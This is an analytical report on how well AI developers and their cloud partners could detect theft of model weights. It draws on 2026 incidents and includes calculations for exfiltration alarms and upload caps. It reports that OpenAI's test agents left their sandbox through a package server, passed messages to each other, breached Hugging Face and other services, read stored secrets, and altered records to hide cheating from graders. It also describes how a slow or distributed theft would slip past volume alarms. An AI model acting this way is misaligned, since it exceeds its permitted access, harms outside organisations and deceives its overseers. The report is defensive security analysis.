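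Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on 26 October. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," and said the company had cut off Cathedral's access "the same day" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

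By saying "some", Anthropic concedes that it didn't flag other activity, but it doesn't specify which. Its alerts didn't stop the agents before they reached the Slack messages and salary data. "The same day" is also ambiguous. If it means the day of Anthropic's first alert, when Anthropic cut the access, monitoring ended the intrusion within hours. If it means the day of Cathedral's report, an earlier alert had failed to stop the intruders, as happened at Target.

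Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral wrote in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. If Anthropic is right, it must have had records of activity that Cathedral left out. Anthropic may have found that activity through an alert, or by searching its logs after Cathedral came forward. Such a search is much easier than detecting an intrusion without a tip-off, because the company already knows whom to look for and roughly when.

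Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI start-up Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings, called them serious, and saw a gap in how Anthropic deals with its software suppliers.

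Anthropic says that Cathedral reached neither source code nor weights, and that it has no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. The second statement is only as reliable as the records behind it, some of which may belong to the suppliers. The test also provides little evidence about the alarms around the weights because, by Anthropic's account, the agents never got that far.

Another group got into Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, by guessing its online location. According to Tom's Hardware, the group relied on information from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, and tried to keep Anthropic from noticing who was using the model. The group apparently still had access when the story was published. It used the model without copying its weights, but it too benefited from a breach at another company.

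### The Hugging Face breach

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI noticed that its own agents were responsible. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July 2026, and the company cut their access on 13 July. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. It also announced that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been slower.

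Hugging Face knew by then that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not who they belonged to. The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had meant to keep them off the internet. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had exposed any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

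In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier signs. The agents had been using a package server, a machine that fetches software for the test computers, to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Security leaders still didn't know of the message system in early July |
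| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff found that the agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the server; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
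| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on them. The 27 June alert differs from those at Target and Capita because OpenAI's staff investigated it and identified the correct source, but they misjudged what the scan meant. A company that runs hacking tests sees activity every day that looks like an attack, so its staff can mistake a real attack for a test.

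The discovery on 20 July also depended on Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and keys, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face therefore had a clue to who was responsible, much as the investigators of the Transavia break-in had found connections leading to NXP.

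### Outgoing traffic and the time to respond

According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. OpenAI rebuilt the server, but the agents got out again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The alert that led to their discovery came eleven and a half days later and concerned the use of accounts, not outgoing traffic. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then went through the package server. OpenAI doesn't mention an alarm from the blocked attempt.

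The package server had a legitimate reason to contact outside machines, so the agents' requests may have been hard to distinguish from its normal work. A thief could likewise try to send weights through a machine that is allowed to connect to the internet. A monitor would then have to check where that machine sends data and how much, not only whether it is allowed to connect.

On 19 July the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which an intruder might use to interfere with the tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so, or say whether any of the secrets would have opened a store of weights.

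People familiar with the attack told Business Standard that the agents took hours to complete a break-in that would take a talented human hacker a couple of weeks. A faster intruder gives the defender less time to notice and respond, so a five-hour response may come too late even if the alert is immediate. Copying the weights would still take time because network capacity limits the transfer speed.

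### Breaches found by looking back

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. On 24 July it confirmed that its models had breached three organisations, the earliest in April, according to Rescana, a security company. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

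If the earliest breach happened in April, it went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, though the evidence existed throughout that time. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts, according to The Deep View, a newsletter, and confirmed the breaches about a day after it started looking. Google's logs had likewise recorded Ding's early uploads long before anyone searched for them.

Rescana adds that the models ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, on infrastructure separate from its internal systems. The case therefore doesn't test whether Anthropic would notice data leaving the network that holds its weights. It does show that the company was not checking these tests closely enough to see its models enter other organisations' systems. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic promised more real-time monitoring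 but did not commit to tests with no outside connection.

None of the three organisations had noticed Anthropic's models, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruder by itself. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts at four online services, and that the company promised to notify the services' owners. OpenAI did not learn until August that its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. A developer that relies on outsiders to report suspicious traffic from its network may therefore wait a long time.

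### How far the incidents bear on weights

The test systems were not used to store model weights, and the amounts of data were small. The largest file for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, which the agents downloaded into its test environment through the package server on 12 July. A one-terabyte model compressed to 100 gigabytes would be about 137 times as large. Package servers are also normally used for downloads, so an equally large file going out should have been more conspicuous.

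A slow thief could stay below that size, however. Spread over the 346 days of Ding's first uploads, the 100 gigabytes would come to less than half the size of that file per day. OpenAI's failure to notice the agents' traffic is therefore more relevant to a slow theft than to one that moves the whole model overnight.

The agents were also less careful than a spy would be. They overloaded the package server until it failed, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. They did try to hide their cheating from the software that graded the tests, including by altering records of their own actions, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. A human thief who tried to avoid the security team would probably have been harder to find.

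On the other hand, OpenAI's staff expected hacking from these machines. An unexplained scan from an accountant's laptop might have alarmed them more, and one near a store of weights more still. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most, so the incident is better evidence about OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 than about the company as a whole.

That environment still matters for weights because researchers train and test models there. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models that drove the attack and locking down their weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint for six days, even though it was searching for every running copy just days after a serious incident. This supports RAND's warning about untracked copies.

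### What the companies claim, and who has checked

OpenAI says it is setting a common standard for monitoring across its research systems, where coverage had evidently been uneven. It is also adding alarms for data theft and unusual traffic volumes on approved network connections, and planting decoys as tripwires. RAND's framework includes such alarms and decoys at SL3, but OpenAI was still adding them to its research systems in August 2026.

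The company also uses software that reads its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, it would have stopped the agents by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the stored secrets. The outcome on 27 June is less certain, because staff believed at the time that they understood the alert.

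OpenAI says that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company reached that conclusion when it already knew what the agents had done. Its technical report doesn't give the number of false alarms the software would raise on an ordinary day. The software reads only what a model writes, so it could help if one of OpenAI's own agents tried to copy the weights, but not if a human intruder did, because a human leaves no chain of thought.

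OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the incident. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and every sign in the table above falls outside those dates. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI (2026) also announced that a board committee would oversee the review. The public account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face's records support the dates of the attack itself.

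Some employees had doubted OpenAI's security before these events. Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which it tests models. OpenAI said it now conducts such reviews. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. If these measures work, OpenAI may be considerably more likely to notice an intruder in late 2026 than it was in July.

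A developer who resigned from Anthropic in September criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*. Within weeks, Cathedral reported that it had accessed Slack messages there. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security credited Anthropic with detecting some of the activity, but told TechRadar that an independent party should verify that the entry points are closed.

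Blocking one route into a network doesn't show that the company would notice the next thief. A staged theft would test this directly. Testers would try to move a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network while someone recorded whether an alarm sounded. The Interior Department's Inspector General ran this kind of test with fake personal records, and RAND calls for such attempts at SL4. OpenAI says it is building automated tests of its controls, but its technical report contains no results from a staged theft of weights.

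## Copies of the weights held by cloud partners and customers

In July 2026 OpenAI could search its own systems for a stray checkpoint, but a developer can't search a network that belongs to another company. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, let cloud companies sell their models, and install copies on some government systems. If an intruder copies the weights from a partner's machines, the developer may learn only what the partner notices and passes on.

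### Who runs the models

The company selling access to a model doesn't always hold its weights. When Microsoft began selling Anthropic's Claude models in November 2025, Anthropic managed the infrastructure they ran on, and Microsoft handled access and billing. In Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Amazon runs Claude itself. According to the 2025 version of Amazon's Bedrock user guide, the developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the software for running and training it into accounts that Amazon's team operates. The developers have no access to these accounts, to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts.

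Amazon designed this separation to protect customers, who may not want Anthropic to read their questions. But it also means that only Amazon could see an intruder in those accounts. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it sells describes a similar separation, in which the service runs in Microsoft's data centres and doesn't interact with OpenAI's own services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, explicitly including their weights and architecture, under an agreement that the two companies announced in October 2025.

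A developer may run even its own service on rented machines. It then keeps the records of who used the model, but the cloud provider controls the building, the hardware and often the software beneath the operating system. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that a developer's weights are therefore at most as secure as its computing providers. He was writing about Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies, which he thought had to include spies at the cloud companies. The same reasoning applies to detection, because the developer's monitoring doesn't cover the provider's staff.

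Governments have copies too. Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies in 2024 on a cloud with no internet connection. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Later that year Google began offering its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, including those cut off from the internet.

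| Arrangement | Example | Where the weights are | Who could see an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service on rented machines | ChatGPT in Microsoft's data centres | On the landlord's hardware, under the developer's software | The developer for its own software, the landlord for the layers below |
| Cloud company runs and sells the model | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | In the cloud company's accounts | The cloud company |
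| Isolated installation | An OpenAI model on Venado | On the site's own computers | The site's staff |
| Customer receives the file | Mistral's early customers | Wherever the customer puts it | The customer |

The contracts that determine whether a host must report a break-in to the developer are mostly secret. In their public terms, cloud companies typically promise to tell customers about breaches of the customers' data, which includes developers that rent machines. When a developer instead supplies a model for the cloud company to sell, its protection depends on unpublished terms, including whether the host must report a suspected loss or only a confirmed one.

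### The Mistral leak

The January 2024 leak that RAND counted involved a customer's copy of the weights. Around 28 January an anonymous account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model that the French developer Mistral sold only as an online service. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and shared with a few customers.

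Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the posting, but that interval doesn't measure how quickly it could detect a theft. The employee had legitimate access to the customer's copy, so the copying may not have left any trace at Mistral. The file was also small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick, since about 70 billion weights at 5 bits each take up about 44 gigabytes.

Mensch added that the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a file. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can trace a leak to its source. He didn't explain how Mistral's mark worked or whether it had identified the customer. A watermark is useful only if the developer sees the stolen copy, as Mistral did because someone posted it publicly.

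### The Fireworks breaches

Two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks, a US company that runs AI models for other businesses, show how slowly customers can learn of a loss from their host. In July, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify among the companies that train and run custom models on its platform. Customers there mostly adapt openly available models, so the breaches did not expose the closed weights of a leading developer. But a customised model can be a trade secret, and Fireworks also held unfinished ones.

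On 6 October, Fireworks AI discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to access customer accounts. In its 9 October notice, the company confirmed access only to stored secrets such as passwords and keys, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported that the company had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

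By then Fireworks had suffered another breach. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run a program of their own, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

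| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks | An intruder had used its internal credentials |
| 9 October | Uber | The intruder had entered Uber's account at Fireworks |
| 13 October | Uber | The intruder had reached its data, including drivers' personal information |
| 24 October | Fireworks | An intruder had reached its development machines |
| 2 November | Notion, a productivity software company | Fireworks had suffered a breach |
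| 6 November | Notion | The intruder might have accessed real customer data |
| 9 November | The public | The October breaches had affected datasets and incomplete models |

Based on the dates in Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Uber took four days to establish that the intruder had reached its data. Fireworks took 34 days from discovering the intruder to announce that unfinished models were affected. A model's owner relying on the public notice would have had little reason to worry in the meantime, though Fireworks may have warned some owners privately before then.

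Notion first believed that the breach had affected only artificial test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, and it didn't have a final list of the exposed data until 8 November. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the 24 October intrusion on the same day. If that intrusion exposed Notion's data, Notion heard of it nine days later and learned after 13 days that real customer data might be involved. If the data was stolen in an earlier breach, the delay was longer. Fireworks' monitoring therefore did little to speed up Notion's response.

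Bloomberg connects the incomplete models to the breach that Fireworks discovered on 6 October, not to the one that came through its cloud provider. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data without distinguishing between the two breaches. Gil writes that the hackers accessed the models, whereas 杨 describes the weights as leaked. Only records of outgoing traffic would show whether the weights were copied out.

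The evidence points to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal keys to paid AI services and sell the access, running up charges on the victims' accounts. In one case that the security firm Wiz traced, the thieves tested a key within 30 minutes of obtaining it and, starting on the fourth day, made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, Infobae reports. An unexpected bill for that much use will eventually alert the victim, but the owner of stolen weights would not be billed for the thieves' use of them.

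Fireworks was one of many hosts affected that autumn. Nine platforms for AI developers disclosed incidents in October, according to Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, and by early November Wiz had counted at least 14. The incident at Nvidia's Brev lasted from 4 to 20 October. Northflank learned of its problem from an outsider, Wiz, and then asked its customers to replace all their keys. Wiz found no common flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to blame a single group.

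A developer has little control over the companies further down the chain. Fireworks hosted its customers' work on machines from a provider those customers may never have dealt with. *Most neoclouds suck at security*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies that rent out AI chips, offers renters a free program that looks for outdated software with known flaws. The program can help them find weaknesses in a provider's machines before an intruder does, but it doesn't test whether the provider would notice a break-in.

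### Keys that lead back to the developer

A partner may also hold passwords or keys to the developer's own systems. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage space that the two companies used to share information. The intruders used the key to copy the contents of that space, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. The copied files included old records of users' sessions with AI coding agents, and some of those records contained more keys. The intruders used these to get into other Cursor tools and take source code that was not in production use.

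Cursor detected the unusual activity through its own monitoring and revoked the key. But the intruders already had another credential, which they used on 29 October to publish a malicious extension that stayed available for about 11 hours. Inc. Russia reports that Cursor notified its customers on 30 October and blocked the last activity it detected on 1 November.

The case suggests an advantage of letting a partner fetch files from storage that the developer controls, because the developer can log every read. That log doesn't cover reads of any copy the partner makes. A host that serves a frontier model needs a local copy, since it can't fetch a terabyte for every question, so the developer would see only the original delivery.

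### What confidential computing changes

On an ordinary server, an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's powers can read the decrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts favoured, keeps the weights inside a protected environment in the hardware. Nvidia has built this protection into its AI chips since the Hopper generation, and Intel and AMD offer it for CPUs.

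1. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the partner the encrypted file and keeps the key on its own server.
2. The partner's machine starts the protected environment, and the hardware signs a report of the software loaded there. This is attestation, the same kind of check that can reveal altered firmware.
3. The developer's server compares the report with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that environment can read.
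4. The environment decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers.

Someone who breaks into the partner's network can then steal the encrypted file but not the key. Cloning a server's disk, as the Brickstorm intruders did, or reading memory from the software that manages the virtual machines would yield only encrypted data. The developer's own server also records each time a machine requests the key.

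| What the intruder controls | Ordinary server | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's storage | Encrypted file, usable if the key is also within reach | Encrypted file without the key |
| The partner's administrator software | Weights in memory | Encrypted memory |
| The software that runs the model | Weights in memory | Weights in memory |
| The physical machine | Weights, with effort | Depends on whether the hardware withstands the attack |

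The third row matters because the software that runs the model has to work with decrypted weights. If an attacker takes over approved software through a flaw, attestation won't reveal it, and the attacker could then smuggle the weights out in the model's answers. The partner's security staff would be less likely to notice, because the hardware keeps them out of the environment too. Any alarm from inside would have to come from software the developer had placed there.

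Physical access is a particular problem with partners because their employees can handle the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory modules. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestation reports, including ones that defeated the protection on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against such physical attacks. With a forged report, a thief could get the developer's server to send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine, and the request would look routine in the developer's log.

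The log might still reveal the theft, but the developer would have to match each request for the key to a particular machine and a restart that the partner had recorded. If a partner ran 500 servers and each restarted twice a month, the developer would receive about 1,000 requests a month, and one more from a thief would hardly change the total. Even matching each request might show nothing wrong if the thief's request replaced a genuine one during a planned restart.

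Machines at an isolated government site can't contact the developer's server, so the site has to keep the key, or a server that issues it, on its own network. Google announced in 2025 that its Gemini installations for customers' data centres would use confidential computing, which can keep the site's administrators from reading the weights. But the request log stays on the site's network, and the developer sees it only if the site sends a copy or lets the developer's staff inspect it.

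Unfinished models, like those affected at Fireworks, are harder to protect in this way. A finished model can run for weeks on the same approved software, but researchers training a model may change their code several times a day and need to inspect the weights when something goes wrong. The developer would have to approve each version or accept a long list of permitted programs, and a thief would need a flaw in only one of them.

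## Calculations of how long it takes to move the weights out

Whoever watches the network, the developer or a cloud partner, a thief who sends the weights over it has to move a very large file. The shortest time this can take is easy to calculate:

time = size ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, measured in bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, moving one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table also covers other speeds and a transfer of 100 gigabytes, the amount a thief might need under RAND's cautious assumption about compression.

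| Speed | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second, a fast data-centre link | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | 100 days |

A transfer of five gigabytes a day averages less than half a megabit per second, less than a video call uses. How much it stands out depends on the network's other traffic.

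### Ordinary traffic

Text is tiny. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, the paper that has its thief hide the weights in the model's answers, assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 30 kilobytes. Images, sound and video are far larger. *Aggressive Compression* also assumes about 100 million daily users, which gives these totals:

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Data for 100 million users | One terabyte as a share of that |
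|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 3 terabytes | 33% |
| The same and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 153 terabytes | 0.7% |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 3,000 terabytes | 0.03% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 116,000 terabytes | 0.0009% |

An extra terabyte in one day would be obvious at a company that sent only text, but it would not show in the totals of a company that also sent video.

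Other estimates for text come out in the same range. Rinberg (2026, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*) guessed that OpenAI produces about one terabyte a day. His footnote starts from one trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, at 2 bytes each. He gives the total as 500 gigabytes, but it is 2 terabytes, which raises his estimate for OpenAI to about 4 terabytes. A commenter on the post estimated that Google produced 7 terabytes a day in July 2025, and that a large data centre now sends 1 to 10 terabytes a day and holds a model of 1 to 10 terabytes. All of these are outsiders' guesses, and they leave out the addressing and formatting data that a service sends with each piece of a streamed answer.

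Backups and transfers between data centres are a harder case because they can contain the weights themselves. A developer that delivers a new one-terabyte model to ten sites sends ten legitimate copies out of the building where it trained the model, and a thief's copy would be an eleventh. The developer can make that copy stand out by sending its own over private links to a fixed list of destinations, so that no legitimate transfer of that size uses the public internet.

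### Copying inside the cluster

Within a data centre, weights move all the time. When thousands of chips train a model together, they share corrections to the weights after each step. These corrections can contain as many numbers as the model has weights, so the internal network may carry the equivalent of a whole model many times an hour. Weights are also copied to serve customers. If a company runs 500 copies of a one-terabyte model and reloads each once a week, its storage sends out 500 terabytes of weights a week, and a thief copying the model once would add 0.2%.

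An alarm on large internal copies would go off constantly. The boundary of the data centre is a better place to watch, because much less data crosses it and there are few routes out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) gives two ways the weights could leave, which are through the internet connection or physically carried out by someone.

Watching the boundary works only if the developer knows every route across it, including ones like the package server that OpenAI's test agents used.

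### What a volume alarm catches

The simplest alarm compares the day's outgoing data with the usual amount. Suppose a site sends 1,000 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 100 gigabytes, and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations above the average, or 1,300 gigabytes. A thief who sends an extra terabyte overnight doubles the day's traffic, which puts it 10 standard deviations above the average and sets off the alarm.

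A slower thief scores less. If the thief spreads a total of S gigabytes over n days, the extra traffic per day is S ÷ n. The security team could add up all n days instead of judging each one alone, but random variation accumulates too, in proportion to the square root of n. With a typical variation of σ a day, the scores are

score of one day = S ÷ (n × σ)

score of the whole period = S ÷ (σ × √n)

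| Total stolen | Spread over | Extra per day | Score of one day | Score of the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1,000 GB | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 GB | 10 days | 100 GB | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 GB | 100 days | 10 GB | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 1 day | 100 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Totaling traffic over several days makes the ten-day theft of a full terabyte just barely detectable, but the other slow thefts would still go undetected. Even this overstates what the defender can detect, because the calculation assumes that normal traffic stays constant. If the service grows by 1% a week, one week's growth adds as much daily traffic as a theft spread over 100 days.

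Monitoring smaller units, such as single machines, makes the alarm more sensitive. If a storage machine that normally sends one gigabyte a day to the outside suddenly sends ten, the jump is conspicuous for that machine but hardly changes the site's total. *Aggressive Compression* points out that inference servers have one predictable job, so any outgoing data that doesn't look like an answer deserves attention. It adds that demand on these servers varies a great deal, which makes a theft somewhat harder to notice.

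The thief can respond by spreading the theft over machines as well as days. Rinberg describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If those servers share the 1,000 gigabytes of ordinary daily traffic equally, each sends 100 megabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte in one day would double each server's traffic, but stealing 100 gigabytes over ten days would add only 1%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* spread the theft over customers' sessions instead. At 128 bytes per session and a billion sessions a month, a 0.64-terabyte model would take five months to steal. At that rate the volume of traffic would look normal, and the developer would have to find the stolen data inside the answers.

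### Capping what leaves

Unlike an alarm, a hard limit on outgoing data doesn't have to distinguish theft from ordinary variation. If a connection can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every server behind it can't remove more than that. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) works out the idea. The approach depends on the weights being large compared with everything the developer legitimately sends out, ideally over the model's whole commercial life.

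Greenblatt gave two reasons to expect this for a company's best model. Under the training recipe he assumed, a model has about one weight for every 20 tokens of training text. He also expected the model to generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, because a company with more demand than that would do better to train a larger model. In addition, most of the tokens a model processes are input, such as customers' documents, which don't need to be sent out.

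To shrink the rest, he proposed dividing the service in two:

1. An inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one holds a weaker model whose theft would matter less. The inner one has a copy of the weaker model too.
2. The outer data centre receives a customer's question and passes it inside.
3. The valuable model writes the answer, and the inner data centre encodes it using the weaker model's predictions. A word that the weaker model considers likely takes almost no data to send.
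4. The outer data centre reverses the encoding with its own copy of the weaker model and sends the customer ordinary text.

The saving comes from a basic result in information theory. A token to which the weaker model assigns probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits to encode. A token given a probability of 99% takes 0.014 bits, one given 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 0.1% takes about 10 bits.

Greenblatt hoped that model output could be encoded in an average of 0.1 bits per token. He supposed that a future GPT-6 would have 100 terabytes of compressed weights and would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. The encoded output would total 10 terabytes, so a thief who used the entire connection for the model's whole life would get a tenth of the weights.

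These assumptions are out of date. The commenter who estimated Google's traffic thought it produced 100 trillion output tokens a month in July 2025, based on a guess that a tenth of all the tokens it processed were output. Six months at that rate would be 600 trillion tokens, close to Greenblatt's 800 trillion, but the same commenter expects models of 1 to 10 terabytes. At 0.1 bits per token, the output would take up 7.5 terabytes, about as much as the larger of those models. At one bit per token, it would take up 75 terabytes. A small experiment that Fabien Roger ran for Greenblatt's post got below one bit per token, and Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. Google's total includes smaller models that it may not need to protect so strictly, so the output of its best model could be smaller relative to that model's weights.

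*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text from language models can be compressed. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, which itself limits outgoing data. On real chatbot conversations, encoding with an ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and adapting the small model to the subject reduced it to 9%. On mathematics and programming tasks, asking the model to rewrite its answer more concisely before encoding reduced the text to about 3%.

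For a site that produces one terabyte of text a day, with a cap exactly equal to its compressed output, a thief who takes over the whole connection would need:

| Answers shrink to | Cap per day | Time to steal one terabyte | Time to steal 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 18% | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| 9% | 90 GB | 11 days | 27 hours |
| 3% | 30 GB | 33 days | 3.3 days |

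Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it and then revises the draft, so only ten bits have to leave. On problems that only the large model had got right, this corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's answers in easier tests and 7% to 38% in harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from asking the questions, since the small model did nearly as well when it answered them itself. Customers paying for the large model would not accept a method that usually fails on hard problems, and Rinberg doesn't consider it ready for use.

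### What a cap costs, and how much time it needs to buy

A developer can't run a service with a cap exactly equal to its average traffic, because a busy afternoon would cut off paying customers. One remedy is a rule that allows short bursts but enforces a strict total over a day. Some headroom still has to remain, and the thief can use it without disturbing anyone. With a cap C and legitimate traffic L, the time needed to steal S gigabytes unobtrusively is

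time = S ÷ (C − L)

If the cap is 1,500 gigabytes a day and customers use 1,000, the thief can use the remaining 500 and remove 100 gigabytes in under five hours. To go faster, the thief would have to displace customers' answers. A commenter on Rinberg's post thought somebody would surely notice if requests failed for a whole day.

The proposal has other drawbacks for the developer's staff and product. Greenblatt suggests that researchers who use the model heavily should work at a site next to the data centre, with its own limit on what they can send out. The weaker model needs computing power on both sides. Training the valuable model to write more predictable answers would reduce the data sent but might make the answers worse. He gave the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to resort to physical theft, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence without that guarantee.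 He says he is not a security expert and that the post took him about four hours to write.

A cap also relies on alarms and staff to detect the theft. It only gives them more time, so whether it is tight enough depends on how quickly they work. Capita's security team took 58 hours to isolate an infected device, so a cap that gives 11 days would have left them ample time. Mandiant's median for espionage was 122 days. To make the theft of 100 gigabytes last that long, the developer would have to limit the thief to about 820 megabytes a day, less than a thousandth of the daily volume of text that Rinberg attributes to OpenAI.

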